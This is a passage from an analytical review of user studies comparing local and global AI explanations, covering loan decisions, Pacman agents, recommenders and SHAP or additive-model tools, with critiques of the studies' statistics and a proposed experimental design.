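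In the job task, the model-centric explanation was global rules or a description of the model's behavior. In the loan task, the model-centric explanation was an anchor, which is computed for one case, and the local explanation consisted of SHAP scores. Most of the 242 people therefore took part in a comparison between two local formats.

When the AI was correct, people with the local explanation were more likely to decide correctly, with odds 1.46 times as high (p = 0.030, 1,066 decisions). High AI confidence had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.83. The paper's text says local explanations raised accuracy by about 6%, but the coefficients in its table imply an increase of 8 to 9 percentage points before rounding, for instance from about 49% to 59% when confidence was low. The loan task accounted for 472 of the decisions, and the paper doesn't report results separately by task, so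 the advantage could come from SHAP scores being easier to use than anchors and have nothing to do with a global summary.

When the AI is right, deciding correctly means agreeing with it, so people may just have accepted more of its outputs, right or wrong. To rule that out, researchers also have to look at cases in which the AI is wrong.

Cau and Spano analyzed 133 decisions in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. They grouped people by need for cognition, meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who scored low and increase it among people who scored high. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.041), but the reduction among low scorers was not significant by itself (p = 0.10).

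The percentages in the text don't match those implied by the coefficients in the paper's table:

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Overreliance in the text | Overreliance implied by the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | about 24% | 80% |

The implied percentages come from adding the relevant coefficients and converting the sum $x$ into a probability:

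$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For people with low scores and a model-centric explanation, $x$ is 1.44, which gives 81%.

A missing coefficient might explain much of the mismatch. The table labels its baseline "hiring", which suggests that the calculation also included a term for the loan task that the paper doesn't print. If that term were about −2.4, the table would imply 28%, 13%, 16% and 27% for loans, which is close to the figures in the text. The effects go in the same direction in the table and the text, but the two differ on whether people usually accepted or rejected the AI's wrong advice.

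The analysis also includes fewer decisions than expected. The loan task alone should have produced 292 decisions of this kind, two from each of 146 people. The table's caption suggests that the analysis included only people with particularly high or low scores. Because there are so few decisions and the p-value is just under 0.05, the result needs to be replicated before anyone chooses a format based on users' personalities.

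### Why the results differ

One reason is that the tasks require different information. A loan officer deciding on Ana's application can use a local explanation to check the facts behind the model's output, such as whether her income figure is documented. An officer predicting the model's outputs for next month's applicants needs to know about the guarantor rule, which Ana's explanation doesn't include. An auditor looking for bad approvals needs repayment records, which neither format contains. The advantage for local explanations in Cau and Spano's data came from decisions about single cases, while the Reddit moderators had to choose rules for thousands of comments at once.

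Results may also differ depending on whether users can check the input directly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives this as the main reason studies disagree about the value of adding global explanations. It argues that a person can read a comment and see whether it is toxic, so a description of the model adds little. People can't tell from a table of numbers about a defendant whether he will reoffend, so they have more reason to want to know how the model uses each number.

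The argument makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. In their survey, Ziadeh and Knoche cite two studies in which global explanations helped and two in which they reportedly only added to people's workload. One of the favorable studies is the 2019 fairness experiment. The other is *Are Explanations Helpful?* by Wang and Yin (2021), which the survey elsewhere cites as finding no effect of global feature importance. One of the unfavorable studies used structured data, not text, according to a table in the survey. The other is the moderation study, in which explanations had no significant effect on workload and people with the global list wrote rules faster.

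The moderation study also shows that people don't always check inputs when they can. Every worker could search for a keyword and read the comments that contained it. People who saw only the classifier's labels searched and explored the most. Those with the list did less, perhaps because the list already gave them words to use.

Ziadeh and Knoche also expect expertise to matter. A doctor can often judge a patient from the raw data, and may care less about the reasons for one output than about how the model works overall. The survey also bases this claim on Wang and Yin's study, although it lists that study as using Mechanical Turk participants. Only 12 of the survey's 41 papers tested the systems' intended expert users. Expertise is unlikely to explain why the heart-disease, fairness and moderation studies and Cau and Spano's reanalysis had different results, because all four used crowdsourced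 participants, not subject experts.

Finally, the formats differed in more than scope. Cau and Spano's loan task compared scores to a rule. The moderation study compared a tool with and without an extra feature. The heart-disease study came closest to isolating scope because it used the same wording to describe one path as to describe all of them, but its global explanations were much longer and described different trees.

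A better experiment would explain one model to four groups of people, giving each group a different format: a local rule, local scores, a set of global rules or a global ranking of features. Comparing the local rule with the global rules would show the effect of scope, and comparing the local rule with the local scores would show the effect of form. If every group predicted outputs for the same new cases, with no explanation of those cases, the results would also show whether people's expectations of the model had become more accurate.

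### Checking whether an explanation contains the answer

Before running such an experiment, researchers can check whether each explanation contains the information the task requires. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train an algorithm, acting as a simulated user, to answer the researchers' question correctly from what a participant would see, such as a case and its explanation. They then measure its accuracy on new examples.

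Low accuracy suggests the explanation lacks the necessary information, in which case people are unlikely to do better. High accuracy means the information is there, but people may still overlook or misread it. Chen and colleagues tried the method on forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and finding faults in a model, and report that it identified which explanations would help people with each task.

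Suppose there are four versions of the loan model, with debt limits of 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Without knowing which one is in use, a user has to predict whether it will approve an applicant with sufficient income, no guarantor and debt of 33%. All four versions approve Ana, whose debt is 20%. If the user is told only that low debt counted in Ana's favor, they can't tell which version is in use. Two versions would approve the new applicant and two would refuse, so the user can't be right more than half the time on average across the four versions.

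The user has difficulty in this example because the debt limit is missing. Either a global summary or a local rule that included the limit would allow a perfect score. If the question were about a low-income applicant with a guarantor, Ana's local rule would no longer be enough, and the user would need the global summary or another explained case.

Simulated users can also learn things that a person wouldn't. An algorithm trained on hundreds of loan decisions might work out the guarantor rule from the decisions alone, even if the explanations were useless. Researchers therefore need to compare it with an algorithm trained on the same cases without explanations, and attribute only the difference between the two to the explanations.

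Global summaries pose another problem. A model's summary is the same for every case, so an algorithm trained on that model alone can't learn how the text relates to the answers. Researchers could train the algorithm on many models, each with its own summary, as with the four debt limits, or use a language model that can already read rules. But Hong and Roth found that language models gained much more from explanations than people did, so a language model's success would show only that the answer can be found in the text.

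## Does showing both formats help?

Showing people both a global summary and local explanations is only worthwhile if they do better with both than with the better of the two alone. None of the main studies of combined formats fully made that comparison. They date from 2019 to 2022 and used game-playing agents or small models.

### Reasons for and against combining them

Each format can provide information the other lacks. A loan officer who has read only the explanation for Ana's case may think the model refuses everyone unlike her, and the full set of rules would correct that. But the officer may not know how to apply the rules. For example, "debt below 30% of income" doesn't specify whether a student loan counts as debt. The explanation for an applicant with a student loan could show whether it does.

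Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about agents in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. Clips of an agent show what it does in many situations but not what information it uses. A local explanation shows what information mattered in one situation, but not how the agent behaves elsewhere.

Showing both formats adds reading time. If the officer has ten minutes to learn about the model, reading Ana's explanation leaves less time for the rules. People may also ignore one of the formats, in which case it only clutters the screen.

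The formats can also contradict each other. Suppose the summary omits the guarantor rule, and the officer reads in a local explanation that the model approved a low-income applicant because she has a guarantor. The model should have refused her according to the summary. An officer who realizes that the summary is incomplete can now predict the model better, but another might dismiss the approval as a glitch or stop trusting both formats. The formats can conflict even when both are accurate. For the lender that refuses people with a fraud conviction, the application method comes first in the averaged ranking, but the fraud record comes first in the explanation for any refused applicant.

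### Better clips or added saliency maps?

Huber and colleagues tested a combination of the two formats on 133 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They trained three neural networks to play Pacman with different rewards: one for the normal game score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each participant saw five short clips of each network playing.

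The researchers varied how they selected the clips and whether the clips included a saliency map, a green overlay marking the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's move. Half of the participants saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, which favored situations where the agent's choice mattered most. The other half saw randomly selected clips, which mostly showed situations the agent often encountered. Within each half, some people saw clips with the saliency map and others saw plain clips.

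In one task, people picked up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for right choices and lost points for wrong ones. In the other, they saw two agents at a time and chose the better player, with a small payment for each correct choice. The table shows how average results changed with each addition:

| Change | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
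|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS clips instead of random ones, no maps | 1.50 to 2.50 (p = 0.008) | 54% to 70% (p = 0.014) |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips instead of random ones, with maps | 0.73 to 2.55 (p < 0.001) | 65% to 71% (p = 0.18) |
| Maps added to random clips | 1.50 to 0.73 (p = 0.97) | 54% to 65% (p = 0.06) |
| Maps added to HIGHLIGHTS clips | 2.50 to 2.55 (p = 0.51) | 70% to 71% (p = 0.31) |

Choosing better situations improved results in all four comparisons, three of them significantly. Adding maps produced no significant improvement, and with HIGHLIGHTS clips it made almost no difference to either task.

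Maps may even have done harm when people saw random clips, where the score for picking objects fell by half. The researchers tested only whether maps helped and got a p-value of 0.97, so a one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.03. Nobody had predicted harm, so this result justifies further study but doesn't establish that maps do harm.

Radensky, Downey and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence for combining formats. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, they write that people who saw both kinds of explanation evaluated the agents better than people who saw either alone. Huber and colleagues invite this reading by noting in their conclusion that the combined group had the highest scores. But its lead over the group that saw HIGHLIGHTS clips alone was 0.05 points on one task and one percentage point on the other.

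The study also had no group with only local explanations. A saliency map has to show some situation, so everyone who saw maps also saw a selection of the agent's behavior. Radensky and colleagues cite the preprint (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020), whose abstract already reports that maps brought no significant improvement in most cases.

People's written descriptions of the agents' strategies are the best evidence that the formats complement each other. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, the descriptions averaged 2.13 points with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pacman, while people with HIGHLIGHTS clips more often identified the agents' goals. But all three agents attended to nearby objects, so knowing this would hardly have helped anyone choose between them.

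Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting, and some people complained that it was hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people also misread widely scattered highlighting as a sign that the agent was considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned what was important.

The 17 people with AI training who completed the agent comparison did better with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them. The experiment shows that this kind of map, laid over video, added little for ordinary users. A local explanation that is easier to read might add more.

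### Showing what each goal contributes

Septon and colleagues tried such an explanation the following year. Reward decomposition shows how much each of an agent's goals contributes to the value of an action. Instead of learning the expected future reward $Q(s,a)$ as a single number, the agent learns a separate number $Q_c(s,a)$ for each goal $c$ and adds them up:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a driving agent expects 8 points from changing lanes, of which 5 are rewards for lane changes, 2 for speed and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. It expects 7 points from accelerating, of which 5 are for speed. It changes lanes, and a bar chart of these numbers shows that it did so because of the reward for lane changes. The chart is a local explanation because the numbers change with the situation.

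The researchers again crossed the choice of situations with the local explanation:

| | Frequent situations | Situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| No bar charts | Videos | Videos |
| Bar charts | Still images with charts | Still images with charts |

The researchers ran one study with 127 people and four agents in a highway simulator, and another with 159 people and three Pacman agents. Participants saw eight situations per highway agent and five per Pacman agent. For each pair of goals, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, they judged which one the agent valued more or whether it valued both equally.

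Bar charts significantly improved accuracy in both studies, whichever situations people saw. By a rough estimate from the published test statistics, a randomly chosen person with charts does better than a randomly chosen person without them about 65% of the time in the highway study and 79% of the time in Pacman. These figures count ties as half, so 50% would mean no effect. Choosing situations with HIGHLIGHTS had a smaller effect. Among people without charts, it helped significantly only in Pacman, where the corresponding figure is roughly 60% to 70%.

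People who had both HIGHLIGHTS situations and charts did not do significantly better overall than people who had charts of frequent situations. This is the reverse of the saliency map study, in which the choice of situations mattered and the local explanation hardly did. In both studies, adding the less helpful component to the more helpful one brought no significant overall gain.

The abstract claims an additional benefit from HIGHLIGHTS when an agent valued two goals almost equally. The paper gives one example from each study, with these shares of correct answers:

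| What people saw | Highway agent: speed over lane changes | Pacman agent: ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations, videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS situations, videos | 26% | 30% |
| Frequent situations with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS situations with charts | 55% | 31% |

The combined group scored highest each time, but the paper reports no significance tests for these questions, and the margins of error are wide. On the highway, the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with charts run from 41% to 69% and from 34% to 54%. In Pacman, the combined group scored only one point higher than the group with HIGHLIGHTS videos, and all four groups scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers.

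The results are hard to generalize because the task suited the charts very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Users had to judge which goal the agent values more, and they could nearly read that off a chart of what the agent expects from each goal. Predicting whether a car will change lanes in a new situation would have been a different test.

The groups with charts also saw still images, while the others saw videos. People in the combined group therefore had the charts but didn't see the moments before and after each important situation. A group shown HIGHLIGHTS videos with charts might have done better, or it might have struggled to follow two things at once, as people who saw saliency maps on video did.

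### A recommender with one explanation or two

Radensky and colleagues included groups that saw only one format. Their 2021 experiments used Semantic Sanity, a system that gives every term a weight and recommends computer science papers whose terms have high weights. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that counted most for a user's feed, and the local explanation listed the two to four terms that counted most for one paper.

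In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Fifteen used two versions in random order, one with local explanations and one with the global explanation. The other 15 used a version with both. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. Compared with people who had only the global explanation (p = 0.015) or only local explanations (p = 0.030), people with both agreed more strongly that they could explain how the system should change to become more relevant.

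Neither difference remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Four comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the researchers made many more. The ratings also measure how confident people felt, and nobody checked whether their suggestions would have improved the feed.

People who had both formats opened an average of 2.7 local explanations each, compared with 9.3 among people who had only local ones. The screen layout may explain part of this gap, since the global list was open from the start and the local explanations appeared inside the same sidebar. For the next experiment, the researchers separated the two formats and gave them more noticeable titles.

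That experiment also had 30 participants, who now worked with ready-made feeds on two topics: misinformation on social media, and educational technology for diverse users. It had three planned measures:

- People judged whether each of six recommended papers was relevant to the topic and rated their confidence. Half of the papers were irrelevant.
- They ranked three new papers in the order they thought the system would rank them. The correct answer put a relevant paper last because the system had wrongly given it a low rank.
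- They rated how well they could explain what should change about the system.

None of the measures differed significantly between the formats. The ranking task was a form of forward simulation, because people had to predict what the system would do even where it was wrong. But each person answered only one such question per format, scored as right or wrong, so only a very large difference could have shown up.

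The researchers then did an unplanned analysis of how long people took. On the misinformation feed, people with both formats took longer to judge the six papers than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.020) or only local ones (p = 0.045). They also took longer than the global group to rank the three papers (p = 0.018). These results come from 22 sessions, seven or eight per format, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The other feed showed no such pattern. In a follow-up with time limits, no format was clearly better for spotting the system's mistakes.

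The paper's abstract makes two claims on this basis:

| Claim in the abstract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Both formats are more helpful than either alone for explaining how to improve recommendations | Uncorrected differences in self-ratings, which the second experiment tried and failed to confirm |
| Both formats are less helpful than the global one alone for finding errors efficiently | Uncorrected, unplanned differences in time on one of two feeds, which the follow-up did not support |

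The abstract uses cautious words such as "suggesting" and "appeared", but omits the corrections and failed confirmations that the paper itself reports. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that showing both formats ensures "the best understanding" of how the system can improve.

The second experiment used slightly different wording from the first and had people judge feeds they hadn't chosen, which may have made it harder for them to say what should change. The two experiments therefore don't confirm that combining formats helps, or that it takes people longer. Radensky and colleagues also note that a paper's title already reveals much about its relevance, so people may not have needed any explanation for these tasks.

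### Linking the formats in one tool

Some tools connect the two formats so users can see where a single case fits into the overall pattern. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* describes SHAPRap, a tool designed for people without technical training. It displays loan requests in a table colored by SHAP value. Above the table, a box plot for each feature value shows the range of SHAP values it usually receives. An orange warning marks any SHAP value far outside that range, so users don't generalize from an unusual case. Short texts explain each element when the user points at it.

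The tool warns users when a case differs from the general pattern, which addresses the problem of the two formats contradicting each other. It also shows how consistent each effect is. A narrow box means that a feature value affects nearly everyone in the same way, while a wide box means that the effect depends on something else. The tool doesn't identify this other factor, but pointing at a warning highlights other unusual values in the same request that might be involved.

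Chromik tested SHAPRap in 2021 on 16 people with graduate degrees. After exploring the tool for 10 to 15 minutes, they predicted the model's output for six loan requests, with the box plots still in view. Six of the 16 did worse than the average for random guessing, even though the chosen requests had few unusual values. Eleven people said they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of them beat guessing. Several found the display overwhelming at first. Everyone had both formats, so the results don't show whether either one alone would have been easier to use.

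Another way to avoid contradictions is to use a model for which both formats contain the same numbers. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built a tool for generalized additive models, which compute an output by adding up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$y=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_M(x_M).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve that converts the value of feature $j$ into its contribution. Together, the curves make up the model, so plotting them gives a global summary with perfect fidelity. A local explanation consists of one point from each curve.

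Suppose the invented loan model awards one point for an income of at least 40,000, one for debt below 30%, and two for a guarantor, and approves everyone with at least two points. It then fits this pattern. These rules are the global summary, and Ana's local explanation is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which the officer can check against them. A more complex model may depend on combinations of features that no such sum can capture.

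Twelve professional data scientists used Gamut to explore models of house prices, heart disease and similar subjects. All of them answered every question about the models, and all moved between the two formats while answering. Beginners in machine learning tended to use local explanations, more experienced participants used the global curves more often, and the most experienced moved easily between the two. One participant noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a local chart added up to a substantial share of the prediction, so looking only at the top features would have been misleading.

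Hohman and colleagues conclude that the formats complement each other. Experts in their study chose to use both when they could, but nobody had to work with just one, so the study can't show that having both made their answers more accurate. Radensky and colleagues cite it and the Pacman study as finding an advantage for both formats similar to the one they found themselves. A few participants using Gamut initially thought the chart for a single case described the whole model.

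### Showing the second format on request

A compromise is to show one format and let users ask for the other. Huber and colleagues plan to start with a summary of the agent's behavior and display saliency maps only when a user wants to know what the agent is attending to. This would put less information on the screen, but people may rarely ask. In the recommender study's first experiment, nine of the 30 researchers mentioned forgetting the local explanations or hardly using them.

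Users also need a reason to open a local explanation. If an officer's summary omits the guarantor rule, the approval of a low-income applicant with a guarantor should surprise the officer and prompt them to open the explanation. Until such a case comes up, nothing on the screen shows that the summary is incomplete, and the officer will keep expecting refusals for these applicants. A tool could reduce this problem by checking each output against the summary and offering the local explanation whenever the two disagree.

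### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give four groups different information about the same model: a global summary, local explanations, both, or only the model's outputs for some example cases. The group with both formats should be compared mainly with the better of the two single-format groups, because outperforming the group without explanations would show only that at least one format is useful.

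A study should present the global summary as rules or a written description instead of selected clips. People can read rules without seeing any particular case, so researchers could give one group only the global summary and another group local explanations of ordinary cases. In the studies of agents, the global summary was itself a selection of cases, so participants never saw local explanations without some form of global summary.

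All groups should have the same total reading time, such as ten minutes, so that people with both formats have to divide their attention, as they would at work. The single-format groups also need enough material to fill the time. For instance, one group could study explanations for eight applicants while the combined group studies explanations for four, plus the rules. Otherwise, the combined group might do better just because it had more information. A second version without a time limit could show whether both formats help patient readers, as long as the researchers record how long people take.

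Afterwards, everyone should predict outputs for new cases without explanations. Some of these cases should come from small groups that the summary omits, and they should be scored separately. The formats contradict each other most often in such cases, and averaging those scores with the scores for ordinary applicants would hide whether seeing both formats helped people notice the gap or just confused them.

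The test would also need many more people. If individual scores typically vary by 15 percentage points around the group average, researchers would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage for the combined format. With 33 per group, as in the saliency map study, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 points. With 15 per group, the difference would have to be at least about 15 points.
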